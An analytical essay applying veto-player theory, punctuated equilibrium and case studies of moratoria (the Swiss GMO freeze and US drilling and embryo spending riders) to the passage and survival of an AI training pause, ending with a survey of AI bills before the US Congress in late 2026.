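In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), Tsebelis tested the theory on labour law. He identified 75 significant laws on working time and working conditions that 15 West European countries adopted between 1981 and 1991, and found that governments passed fewer when their parties were further apart. Ganghof puts the difference between the most divided coalition and a single-party government at about one law, when the average country passed only five in the whole period.

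The data also fit Tsebelis's prediction that the number of laws would vary more among governments whose parties held similar positions than among divided ones.

But Ganghof found that the main result depends heavily on four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of them lasted unusually long, which gave them more time to pass laws, and without the four the effect is no longer statistically significant. Tsebelis can answer that he controlled for how long governments lasted. He can also answer that his theory predicts a few united governments will pass exceptionally many laws, but four governments are still not much support for a general theory.

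Angelova and colleagues ran a far larger test. They coded more than 1,000 reports on 13 West European countries from about 1985 to 2005 and recorded each concrete change in social, labour, economic and tax policy. This gave them about 5,600 reform measures, or nearly 18 a year in an average country. They placed the parties on a left–right scale using their election manifestos, and measured the distance between the two governing parties furthest apart.

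This distance had no detectable effect across all governments, but in minimal winning governments the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year when the governing parties agreed to about 14 when they were as far apart as any in the data. Tsebelis's labour-law figures also show a statistically significant effect only for minimal winning governments. The most likely explanation is that vetoes matter, but Tsebelis assigns them to the wrong parties when a government has more votes than it needs for a majority, or too few.

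This result is only limited evidence about an AI pause. Angelova and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as a powerful second chamber. Their finding is therefore about coalition partners and is little help in judging the effect of presidents or courts. They also counted reforms without weighting them, so a small change in benefits counts as much as a sweeping one. The effect is also modest compared with other influences on reform. Letting the effect of distance differ between types of government raised the model's measure of fit only from about 0.30 to 0.31, while a recession year brought roughly a quarter more reforms.

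Other tests have had mixed results. Amie Kreppel found that Italian governments with more parties passed fewer laws. In Ireland between 1949 and 2000, the distance between governing parties had only a marginal effect on the number of significant bills. Bernhard Boockmann found no support for the theory in the ratification of 52 international labour conventions by 17 countries. A rival model, in which each minister decides policy in her own field, did better in his comparison. Thomas Bräuninger found that the veto player model did better than its competitors on government spending.

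These studies mostly count new laws, but supporters of a pause also need to know whether veto players keep old policies in place. Tsebelis cites two studies on this. Robert Franzese found that rich countries with many veto players kept their existing budget patterns. Italy, with a high debt, kept running high deficits, and Switzerland, with a low debt, kept running low ones. Single-party governments could depart from the pattern in either direction. Daniel Treisman studied inflation in 87 countries during the 1970s and 1980s and found that federal systems preserved low inflation in rich countries and high inflation in developing ones. This is fairly good evidence that veto players protect good and bad policies alike, though a budget pattern is easier to keep than a ban that a powerful industry wants to end.

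### Ganghof's objections

Ganghof accepts that people with vetoes use them, but doubts that the tests confirm much beyond that. One of his complaints is that researchers can nearly always find a veto player once they know what happened. When a single-party British government made concessions on pensions, Giuliano Bonoli counted separate veto players within the cabinet, which made the theory fit the case. Tsebelis did something similar for the United States. David Mayhew had found that Congress passed about as many important laws when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency as when one party controlled both. Tsebelis explained that major bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so they nearly always need support from both parties. This explanation is probably right, but Tsebelis offered it after seeing the result.

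Measuring what the players want is harder still. Politicians have views about outcomes, such as growth or safety, and views about policies, such as a tax rate or a cap on computing power. The theory uses their views about policies, but surveys and manifestos mostly reveal their views about outcomes. Two parties could care equally about safety but disagree about whether a pause would achieve it. A party's place on the left–right scale is also poor evidence of how it would vote on a training cap.

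This matters most when events change people's minds. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed, and Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found smaller cuts in countries with more than one veto player. Yet Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand cut taxes about as deeply as Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives did in Britain. Ganghof argues that the American reform convinced finance ministers of all parties that high company tax rates no longer worked. If so, the veto players within each country should also have moved closer together, and their number should not have mattered for company taxes. When he corrected errors in the data, the effect disappeared. An AI disaster could likewise persuade old opponents in a divided government that they need the same restriction.

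Ganghof and Schulze report that Tsebelis responded to such criticism by calling for better measures of policy preferences, and by recommending veto points as a substitute where researchers have no such data. They object that better measures can improve predictions without explaining the preferences themselves. If five central bankers must agree on an interest rate, a researcher who questioned them in the coffee break just before the vote would predict the result perfectly but still not know why they wanted that rate.

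Ganghof also objects to the assumption that parties care only about policy. An opposition party may reject a bill it likes because the government would get the credit. He measures this with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the largest distance from its ideal point that a party will accept, divided by the distance between its ideal point and the status quo. In Tsebelis's model the ratio is 1, so a party accepts any bill that improves on the status quo.

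Suppose a minority government with an ideal point of 1.5 needs the votes of an opposition party at 8, and the country has no limits on AI. The government will accept a cap up to 3. If the opposition cared only about policy, it would accept almost any cap. With a ratio of 0.6, it will accept only a cap within 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 steps of its ideal point, so the cap must be at least 3.2. No cap can pass, even though both parties would prefer a cap at 2 to no limits. The ratio can also exceed 1, for instance when a small governing party accepts a policy it dislikes in order to stay in office.

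Tsebelis answers that parties have already taken elections into account when they choose their policy positions. Ganghof's later comparison of income tax reforms in seven countries gives this view some support. He concluded that a simple model of policy differences explained events no worse than one that included re-election.

A more basic criticism is that vetoes have different sources. A constitution gives a second chamber its veto, but a coalition partner has one only because the other parties need it. Anthony McGann argues that a party in the middle has more power than a party at the edge because it can threaten to find new partners. In countries with many parties but few institutional veto players, he therefore expects policy to change more easily than Tsebelis does. A party that holds a ministry may also have more influence than its partners. *Ministerial Autonomy, Parliamentary Scrutiny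 and Government Reform Output in Parliamentary Democracies* (Bäck, Müller and colleagues, 2021) observes that such a party has better information and more control over proposals, although parliamentary oversight lets its partners monitor it. So a pause that depends on a small party at the edge of a coalition is less secure than a simple count of veto players would suggest.

Ganghof concludes that veto player theory works better as a framework than as a falsifiable theory, because researchers can always blame a failed prediction on their list of players or their measure of preferences. That seems right. The theory can help identify whose consent an AI pause needs and who could defend the pause later, but it cannot reliably estimate the probability that a given country will adopt one.

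### Long stillness and sudden jumps

Veto player theory takes everyone's position as given, so it cannot explain why many positions would shift at once. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed an explanation, which they called punctuated equilibrium, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993).

In their account, a legislature can pay serious attention to only a few problems at a time, so it leaves the rest to specialists, who often share a favourable view of their subject. Warning signs accumulate without much effect, partly because formal rules make change difficult and partly because nobody powerful is paying attention. In later work, Jones and Baumgartner call these obstacles friction. Eventually an event or a campaign makes the subject impossible to ignore. New people with different views take it up, and policy may then change much more than if politicians had responded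 to each warning as it came.

American nuclear power is one of their main cases. In the 1950s and 1960s, a small circle of officials, legislators and companies promoted it with little opposition. Critics then took their objections to courts, state regulators and other committees of Congress, and the public came to associate reactors with danger instead of progress. Much of this happened before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, so a disaster may complete a change that was already under way.

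Baumgartner and Jones also studied yearly changes in American federal spending. Most changes were tiny. Moderate changes were rarer, and very large ones more common, than in a bell curve, as one would expect if pressure builds up behind an obstacle.

Baumgartner and Jones's theory and Tsebelis's both predict long periods without change where many people can block it. Tsebelis expects the changes that do occur to be small, while Baumgartner and Jones expect some to be very large. Studies that count reforms without measuring their size cannot settle the question. The two views can be combined, because if events move all the veto players' preferences far from an old law, the winset becomes large and even many veto players can agree on a big change.

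Applied to a pause, the friction account implies that modest AI incidents will often change very little. The economists Allan Drazen and William Easterly make a similar point about economic reform, which they say happens only when times are "*very* bad (and not just bad)". After a catastrophe, a government could move from no limits to a broad ban within weeks. It would probably use whatever draft was ready, and it might forbid more than the catastrophe justified.

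The accounts differ most about the years after that. In Tsebelis's model, a pause ends once every veto player has come to dislike it. In Baumgartner and Jones's account, it might survive because politicians have moved on to other problems and repeal would require their attention. The agency that enforces the pause also has staff and a budget to defend. A pause could last for years this way without a committed supporter among the veto players.

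Inattention does not reliably protect a pause, though. It also keeps politicians from correcting the rules as training methods improve or evidence about the danger changes, so the law drifts further from what anyone wants. If a foreign rival then announced a breakthrough, politicians would turn their attention back to the pause, and a government that had ignored it for ten years might abolish it in a month. Under this account, a pause is more likely to end abruptly than through the gradual, supervised loosening that most advocates of a temporary pause envision.

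## How a moratorium's legal design affects its survival

Veto players defend the status quo, and a law's wording determines what that is when nobody acts. A ban with no end date stays in force, while one that expires at the end of the month lapses. This default can matter more than the number of veto players, because it determines whether the ban's supporters or its opponents have to persuade all of them.

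In the imaginary coalition, the three parties could not cut the inherited cap below 4 after the election, but without an inherited cap they would have agreed on 2 at most. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, would have removed the old cap and left them with at most 2. Such a clause lets the party most reluctant to have a cap, rather than the party most committed to it, decide how much of it remains.

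### Four designs

An open-ended ban stays in force unless every veto player agrees to repeal it. This makes it hard to remove but also hard to pass, because a reluctant party knows it may never be able to undo the decision.

Before its expiry date, a ban with a sunset clause is as hard to repeal as a permanent one. On that date, it lapses unless every veto player agrees to renew it, so any one of them can end it by doing nothing. For this reason, some parties that would block a permanent ban will accept a temporary one.

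A licensing rule makes an activity illegal until an agency approves it. The restriction continues without a vote to renew it, and if the agency approves nothing, the rule works as a ban. The European Union stopped admitting new genetically modified crops in roughly this way between 1998 and 2004. But the agency can also lift the restriction alone, one approval at a time, so whether the restriction lasts depends on who runs the agency and who can replace them.

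The effect of a licensing law depends heavily on whether developers may proceed when the agency doesn't respond. Under American drug law, a clinical trial may begin 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives the application, unless the agency objects. An AI licensing law with the same rule might delay a training run by only a month. If the law instead treated silence as refusal, an understaffed or hostile agency could hold up every training run for years.

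A legislature can also forbid an agency to spend money on something and renew the prohibition each year. In the United States, legislators usually do this with a rider, a clause they attach to a larger spending bill.

| Design | If nobody acts | Who must agree to keep it | Who must agree to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended ban | It continues | Nobody | Every veto player |
| Ban with a sunset clause | It ends on the expiry date | Every veto player, at expiry | Every veto player before expiry, nobody at expiry |
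| Licensing rule | The activity stays illegal | Nobody | The agency for each approval, every veto player for the rule itself |
| Yearly funding ban | It ends with the budget | Every veto player, every year | Nobody, but blocking a renewal can mean blocking the budget |

The yearly funding ban is hard to remove, although it is formally the weakest of these designs because the House, the Senate and the President must all accept it again every year. A president who dislikes a rider has to veto the entire spending bill. If no bill passes, much of the government shuts down, which few politicians will accept just to remove one clause.

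Riders also tend to carry over from one year to the next. When Congress misses its budget deadline, it usually passes a stopgap. The one in U.S. Congress' *H. R. 5371* (2025) continued spending "under the authority and conditions" of the previous year's laws, and those conditions include riders. Another stopgap funds the government until 11 December 2026, and Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reports that the most likely next step is yet another. Full budgets copy old riders too. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* lists clauses in the 2026 budget law that Congress has repeated since 2016, including one about overtime pay for insurance adjusters after disasters. As long as nobody powerful objects, a rider can work much like an open-ended ban.

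### The Swiss freeze on modified crops

In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops. Campaigners had proposed it through a popular initiative, which needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. The ban went into the constitution with an expiry date of 27 November 2010, so parliament could not lift it early by ordinary law. Extending it required approval from both chambers of parliament, and from voters if opponents collected 50,000 signatures for a referendum.

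Either chamber could therefore have ended the ban by doing nothing, but neither did. In *GMO-free agriculture* (2009), the Swiss Federal Council asked for three more years to "win time" for research. Parliament has now extended the ban five times. According to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, the latest extension, in June 2025, runs to the end of 2030. By then the ban, which voters approved for five years, will have lasted twenty-five.

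None of the recent votes was close. The lower house passed the previous extension by 144 votes to 27 (AgroPages, *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*) and the latest by 153 to 42 (Bluewin, *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*). In the upper house, nobody voted against the latest extension and two members abstained (Swissinfo). The original bill would have added only two years, but the government asked for five.

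A sunset clause ends a ban only if some veto player wants it to end, and hardly any did in Switzerland. The Swiss ban on growing genetically modified crops also caused little disruption, because farmers had never grown them and the ban does not cover field trials or the import and sale of genetically modified food and animal feed.

The reasons for extension barely changed either. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements* records that in 2015 the government wanted time to work out how modified and ordinary crops could coexist, and that in 2016 it proposed confining modified crops to designated areas. In 2025 the stated aim was still to gain time. Banning something until a difficult question is settled may remove most of the pressure on a government to settle it.

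Opponents of the freeze could not end it, but each expiry date gave them a chance to narrow it, because parliament had to reconsider what the ban should cover. At the 2021 renewal, members of two liberal parties tried to exempt plants produced by gene editing, which can change an organism's DNA without adding genes from another species. The lower house refused. Parliament later opened a path for the technique while keeping the freeze, a decision that Swissinfo says some speakers praised as a compromise with scientists. In 2024 the government announced a separate law on new breeding methods, which it intended to send to parliament in early 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years*.

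### American spending riders

The American moratorium on offshore drilling began in 1981, when Congress used a spending rider to bar the Interior Department from funding oil and gas leases off Northern California. *Chronology of Moratoria on Offshore Drilling* records that nearly all of California's members of Congress, from both parties, supported the rider. A Democratic House and a Republican Senate passed it, and President Reagan signed it. The rider bound private companies because the federal government controls the seabed beyond state waters, and companies could not drill there without a lease from the department.

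Congress renewed the offshore oil and gas moratorium 26 times, but the area it covered varied. Hagerty (2011), in *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*, puts it at 54 million acres in 1984, 8 million from 1986 to 1988 and 84 million in 1990. In 2003 Congress dropped an area off Alaska at the request of Alaska's delegation. If each renewal had had an independent 90% chance of passing, the moratorium would have had only about a 6% chance of surviving all 26. For an even chance of surviving, it would have needed about a 97% chance at each renewal. The votes were not independent, but renewal must have been close to automatic in most years.

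Renewal of the offshore drilling moratorium stopped being routine in 2008, when petrol prices rose above four dollars a gallon. An attempt to lift the moratorium failed in a House subcommittee by 6 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf*. But Congress needed a stopgap spending bill by the end of September, five weeks before an election, and its Democratic leaders chose not to fight President Bush over drilling. They left the moratorium out of the bill, and it lapsed without Congress ever enacting a repeal.

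Two other drilling bans in force that year allow an unusually direct comparison of designs. The first President Bush had issued one in 1990, and President Clinton had extended it to 2012. In June 2008 the younger President Bush promised to keep this ban until Congress lifted its own, but he lifted it in July. He could do so alone, even though the ban had four years left to run. The other was a 2006 law that closed most of the eastern Gulf of Mexico until 2022. It survived because Congress would have had to pass a new law to end it early.

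Legal form was probably not the only reason the 2006 ban lasted. The law was part of a bargain that opened 5.8 million acres elsewhere and gave some Gulf states 37.5% of the revenue from certain leases, so several groups would have lost something if the bargain had collapsed. Still, the oil price was the same for all three bans, and the only one to last was the one that needed no renewal and that no single person could lift.

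Two riders on human embryos have lasted so far. One, the Dickey–Wicker amendment, has prohibited federal spending on research that creates or destroys human embryos since the 1996 budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* (2013) reports that the amendment halted work on federal guidelines for embryo research. Both chambers kept it in their bills for the 2026 budget, according to *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), a list by ERLC, the policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention. Privately funded research remains legal under federal law.

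The other rider, which dates from the 2016 budget, forbids the FDA to spend money on applications for research in which an embryo is "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification" (quoted in Wagner, *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*). A spending ban alone might have backfired, because a trial can begin if the FDA stays silent for 30 days, so the rider also prevents such applications from taking effect. The House's bill for 2027 includes both provisions (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). Because a trial needs the FDA's permission, the rider stops private companies too.

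### Why the drilling ban lapsed and the embryo bans did not

Both embryo riders nearly disappeared. The Scientist's *Notebook* recounts that researchers were briefly celebrating in June 1996 when the full House Appropriations Committee voted to continue the research ban. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the gene-editing rider out of its draft, and the full committee restored it by voice vote. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that the committee's chairwoman disliked the rider but accepted it. The subcommittee chairman, who had removed it, came to see it as a safeguard until the committees responsible for health policy could write a proper law, and Congress was still using it seven years later.

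The riders had the same legal default as the drilling ban, so politics must explain their different fates. Voters could connect the drilling ban with a price they paid every week, even though new leases would have taken years to produce any oil. They have no such price to connect with the embryo riders. John Eppig, a scientist at the Jackson Laboratory, said in 1996 that no politician would win votes by lifting the research ban, because the benefits were too hard to explain.

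The embryo riders also have more committed defenders than the drilling ban had. Opponents of abortion group the research ban with other riders, including the Hyde amendment, which prohibits federal funding for most abortions. A party that removed one could expect a fight over all of them, with the whole health budget at stake. In 2008 the defenders of the drilling ban chose not to risk a government shutdown over it just before an election.

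Scientists also found ways to work within the research ban, which became much less restrictive even though its text stayed the same. They used private and state money to derive stem cells, which destroys the embryo, and federal money to study the cells afterwards. California's voters alone approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004. But the arrangement was fragile, and in August 2010 a federal judge stopped the federal funding. Many projects then depended on a clause written before human embryonic stem cells were first derived, according to Scientific American's *A 1996 Federal Budget Amendment Darkens the Future*. An appeals court reversed the judge's order in 2011, partly because Congress had renewed the amendment every year while knowing that the government funded such work, according to Drug Discovery News' *Embryonic stem cell research*.

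### How a ban changes its own opposition

Political scientists call this effect policy feedback, meaning that a policy changes the people and organisations that later fight over it. Paul Pierson set out the idea in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). Government programmes give some groups money and a reason to organise, and people make plans that would be hard to undo, so a policy can create its own defenders.

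Eric Patashnik applied this to American reforms in *Reforms at Risk* (2008). Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the reform lasted. New carriers entered the market, old ones rebuilt their networks or went bankrupt, and Congress closed the agency that had set fares. Soon hardly anyone was left who could restore the old system. The tax reform of 1986, which removed many special exemptions, gradually eroded because the groups that had wanted exemptions still existed and went back to asking for them.

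By the same reasoning, a ban should last when the restricted industry shrinks or finds other income, and weaken when the industry keeps growing elsewhere. The drilling ban fits this well. It never covered the western Gulf, where companies kept drilling and learned to work in deeper water. In March 2008, a single lease sale in the central Gulf brought in a record $3.7 billion in winning bids. When the politics changed, a rich industry with ships and engineers was already working next to the closed areas. The stem cell scientists, who might have led a campaign against the Dickey–Wicker amendment, had less reason to do so.

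Heritable gene editing will be a harder test, because the field is advancing while the rider is in force. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that researchers have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. If a clinic abroad produced healthy children this way, American parents who carry such genes could give the rider's opponents the constituency they have lacked.

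### Do temporary bans become permanent?

In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett divided moratoria into those that had become permanent and those that ended quickly. The first group included the 1958 halt on nuclear tests and the restrictions on human cloning and heritable gene editing. The second group consisted of the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments, the 2014 pause on American funding for research that can make viruses more dangerous, and the FDA's 2013 action against home genetic tests. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

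His examples fit these groups loosely. The nuclear test moratorium collapsed rather than hardened. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed within weeks, and 1962 had more nuclear tests than any other year. The 1963 treaty came after this collapse and left underground tests legal. The FDA ordered one company, 23andMe, to stop selling health reports that the agency had not approved. It began to approve some of them in 2015, so this was ordinary licensing. The pause on virus research lasted three years, and President Trump ordered a new one in 2025. Recombinant DNA is the best example of a moratorium that ended quickly, though scientists returned to work under new safety guidelines.

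The American restriction on heritable gene editing has to be renewed every year, and so did the drilling ban. Barnett's two groups leave out moratoria like these and the Swiss one, which are legally temporary but last for decades because legislators keep renewing them. Such moratoria can still end. An observer in 2005 could reasonably have called the drilling ban permanent, but it ended three years later. No one has a complete list of moratoria from which to calculate how often temporary ones become entrenched, and the ones people remember are probably unusual.

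Barnett is right that an expiry date does not guarantee that a pause will end. He also cites Germany, where a three-month halt on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a complete exit. He expects governments to extend an AI pause because nobody will be able to prove advanced AI safe within six months, and perhaps not within decades. That lack of proof would automatically prolong a pause under a licensing rule, but under a sunset clause the pause ends unless every veto player considers the lack of proof a good reason to renew it. Swiss politicians did accept unfinished research as a reason, but they gave up very little by waiting.

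### Six months, five years or no end date

A six-month AI pause with a sunset clause would probably end on time. Most of the people who adopted it would still be in office, but renewal would need the consent of the most reluctant among them. Six months is also too short for policy feedback to build support for it. Developers would keep their researchers and chips, work on whatever the law still permitted, and lobby against an extension from the first day. If the law instead required an agency to approve large training runs after the six months, an unsure agency could continue the pause for years without another vote.

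A yearly funding ban, attached to a spending bill as a rider, would accomplish little in the United States at present. Riders stopped drilling and gene-edited embryos because both already needed the government's permission, but American developers need no federal licence to train a model. A rider against frontier training would restrict government laboratories and leave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google free to continue. If Congress first created a licensing agency, a rider that stopped the agency from reading applications could halt the whole industry, provided that unanswered applications counted as refused.

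A five-year pause would have to survive at least one national election in nearly every democracy. The Swiss record is encouraging, but it overstates how durable the same design would be for AI, because Switzerland gave up a crop its farmers had never planted, while an American pause would take away the product on which some of the country's most valuable companies have staked their future. The drilling ban is a closer parallel, and a foreign rival's breakthrough could undermine an AI pause as the petrol price undermined that ban. Developers might adapt, as the stem cell scientists did. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves existing models in use, so companies could earn money by building products around them, and some might even welcome a law that spared them the cost of the next training run. But the same revenue could fund a campaign to end the pause, and it is hard to say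 which effect would be larger.

Supporters of a pause may overlook that a sunset clause lets a legislature repair it, though at the risk of weakening or losing it. In the original coalition, the Growth party would veto any attempt to restore a cap that better training methods had loosened from 6 to 4. If the law expired, the parties would bargain from no cap again and could agree on anything from 3 to 6, depending on who drafted the renewal.

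An open-ended pause avoids that risk, but it is the hardest kind to pass and would be the hardest to correct if it proved a mistake. Much would depend on who could declare it over, which the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence leaves open. If a law gave that decision to an agency, the ban would become a licensing rule, and a president who controlled the agency could end it with one appointment. If the law gave the decision to nobody, the ban would stay in force until every veto player consented to repeal it, even if scientists all agreed that the danger had passed.

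Legislators can also choose which rules apply after a pause expires. When the drilling ban lapsed, companies still needed the government to schedule and hold lease sales, and by May 2011, more than two years later, it had held none in the reopened areas. The United States has no similar requirement for frontier AI, so developers could start their largest training runs the day after a pause ended. A law could make the restart gradual by having licensing begin on the expiry date. But veto players who would accept a pause only because it ends might realize that a strict enough licensing agency could in effect extend it.

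## The United States: a pause passed by Congress

An open-ended ban on frontier training, a ban with a sunset clause and a new licensing agency would all require an act of Congress. As of December 2026, no such act limits what developers may build. Passing one would be slow, and the bill could fail at many stages, but a president could not revoke the law alone, as he can an executive order.

### From committee to courtroom

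A bill goes first to a committee, whose chair can decline to schedule it. If the committee approves it, the majority party's leaders decide whether the full chamber will vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were publicly pressing Senate leaders for a vote on a joint AI bill. Members of both parties told the Associated Press that no bill would advance. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." His remark resembles Baumgartner and Jones's theory that long periods of stable policy are interrupted by short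 bursts of major change.

Getting a bill through Congress takes longer than drafting it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took only seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026. But any bill that has not passed when a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

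The House passes bills by simple majority. The Senate does too, but a minority can block a vote by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators. *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) explains that a senator no longer has to hold the floor and keep talking, because an objection is enough. Budget reconciliation bills, which deal with taxes and spending, are exempt from the filibuster and need only 51 votes, but the Byrd rule excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. That rule would exclude a ban on training runs, though it might allow a very heavy tax on them.

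The President can then sign the bill or veto it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

The last veto player is the courts, where developers would probably argue that training a model is protected speech, or that a halt takes their property without compensation. The nearest precedent suggests they would struggle. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The House passed the bill eight days after its introduction, leaders attached a version to a foreign aid package, and it was law within two months. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, rejecting a free speech challenge. But the justices gave great weight to Congress's fears about a foreign adversary, and that reasoning would be less help in defending a law that restrains American companies.

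Vague drafting would be a bigger risk. Since 2024 federal judges have interpreted unclear statutes for themselves instead of deferring to the agency in charge. They also expect clear wording when Congress gives an agency power over a large part of the economy. *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (Newsweek, 2026) quotes Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert who doubts that a legal mechanism exists for a federally mandated pause on the whole industry. Congress could create one, but it would have to do so explicitly.

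### Which votes decide

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel adapted the spatial model to these rules in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). He lines up all the legislators by ideal point and ignores their parties. The few who matter individually are the pivots, members whose vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

On the earlier scale, where 0 means no limits on AI and 10 means a full halt, the order runs from the strictest legislator to the most permissive. A pause needs the 218th of the 435 representatives and the 60th senator. It also needs either the President or, to override him, both the 67th senator and the 290th representative. Let *h* stand for a representative's ideal point, *s* for a senator's and *p* for the President's. Starting from no limits, each will accept a cap up to twice his or her ideal point, so the strictest cap that can pass is

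2 × min( *h*<sub>218</sub>, *s*<sub>60</sub>, max( *p*, min( *s*<sub>67</sub>, *h*<sub>290</sub> ) ) ).

Suppose the 218th representative is at 6 and the 290th at 2.5, while the 51st senator is at 5, the 60th at 3 and the 67th at 2. A President at 1 would veto any cap above 2, but Congress could override his veto of any cap up to 4. If the President moved to 5, the limit would rise only to 6, because the 60th senator would block anything higher.

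| Strictest cap that can pass | President at 1 | President at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate needs 60 votes to end debate | 4 | 6 |
| Senate needs only a simple majority | 4 | 10 |

Abolishing the filibuster would make a pause much easier to pass if the President supported it. It would not help if he opposed it, because overriding a veto takes more Senate votes than ending debate.

Krehbiel's model assumes that any bill with enough support gets a vote. But leaders can block a vote, as the eleven bills stuck after committee illustrate. The formula therefore gives the most that Congress could pass, and Congress often passes less.

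### The parties in January 2027

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers. In *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, Stevenson (2026) calculates the Republican votes a bill would need if every Democrat supported it, counting two independents as Democrats and using NBC's estimate of 259 Democratic seats in the House. Ending debate in the Senate would take four Republican senators. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take eleven Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, told Stevenson that such coalitions no longer looked inconceivable.

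The 60-vote rule will probably stay. On 1 December, Chuck Schumer kept the Senate Democratic leadership against a challenger who wanted to abolish the filibuster, and Mesa reports that Schumer has refused to commit either way. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, describes the party as divided on the question.

Party is a poor guide to a legislator's position on AI, though, and the count of 56 overstates support for a pause. Representative George Whitesides, a Democrat who co-founded a House caucus on AI safety, calls the choice between doing nothing and banning AI "a false choice". Senators who share his view would vote for safety testing but against a halt. Among Republicans, Hawley has a safety bill, and John Kennedy announced one that would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. Four Republican votes for rules of that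 kind look attainable. A training cap could need more than four, because each Democratic defection would require another Republican vote, and the senator who casts the deciding 60th vote might not be a Republican.

President Trump's position is less clear. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* reported in June 2026 that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. By October his administration was running what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for new models. He might sign a law that resembles this system, or he might prefer to keep using the power at his own discretion. Nothing he has done suggests that he would sign a law halting training.

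### What the bills would restrict, and when

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or sell them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models do to others. The provision most relevant to a pause would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, make companies accept "bounds on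 the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also make them keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

This would be an AI pause in the strict sense if CAISI used the power, but the bill would not require it to. The bill would create a licensing rule that could range from light supervision to a near halt, and officials who answer to the President would decide how strict to make it.

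Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Because it limits only release, a company might still use an unapproved model to build the next one.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require less and set no binding federal safety standards. The July version, which she wrote with Obernolte, shows the approach. Developers would publish risk assessments, report serious incidents and submit to checks by licensed outside verifiers, and a violation would cost up to $1 million a day, according to a section-by-section summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Obernolte has not joined the new version.

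Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to ban superintelligent AI. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). As the title suggests, critics think models already on the market have these traits. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

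| Proposal | Limits on development | Limits on release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Possible, through caps on capability growth | Commerce Secretary can block a model | Commerce Department, including CAISI |
| MONITOR Act | None directly | Approval before every release | New regulator in Commerce |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | None directly | Government can block dangerous models | New regulator in Commerce |
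| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Follows from the ban | Congress, in the law itself |

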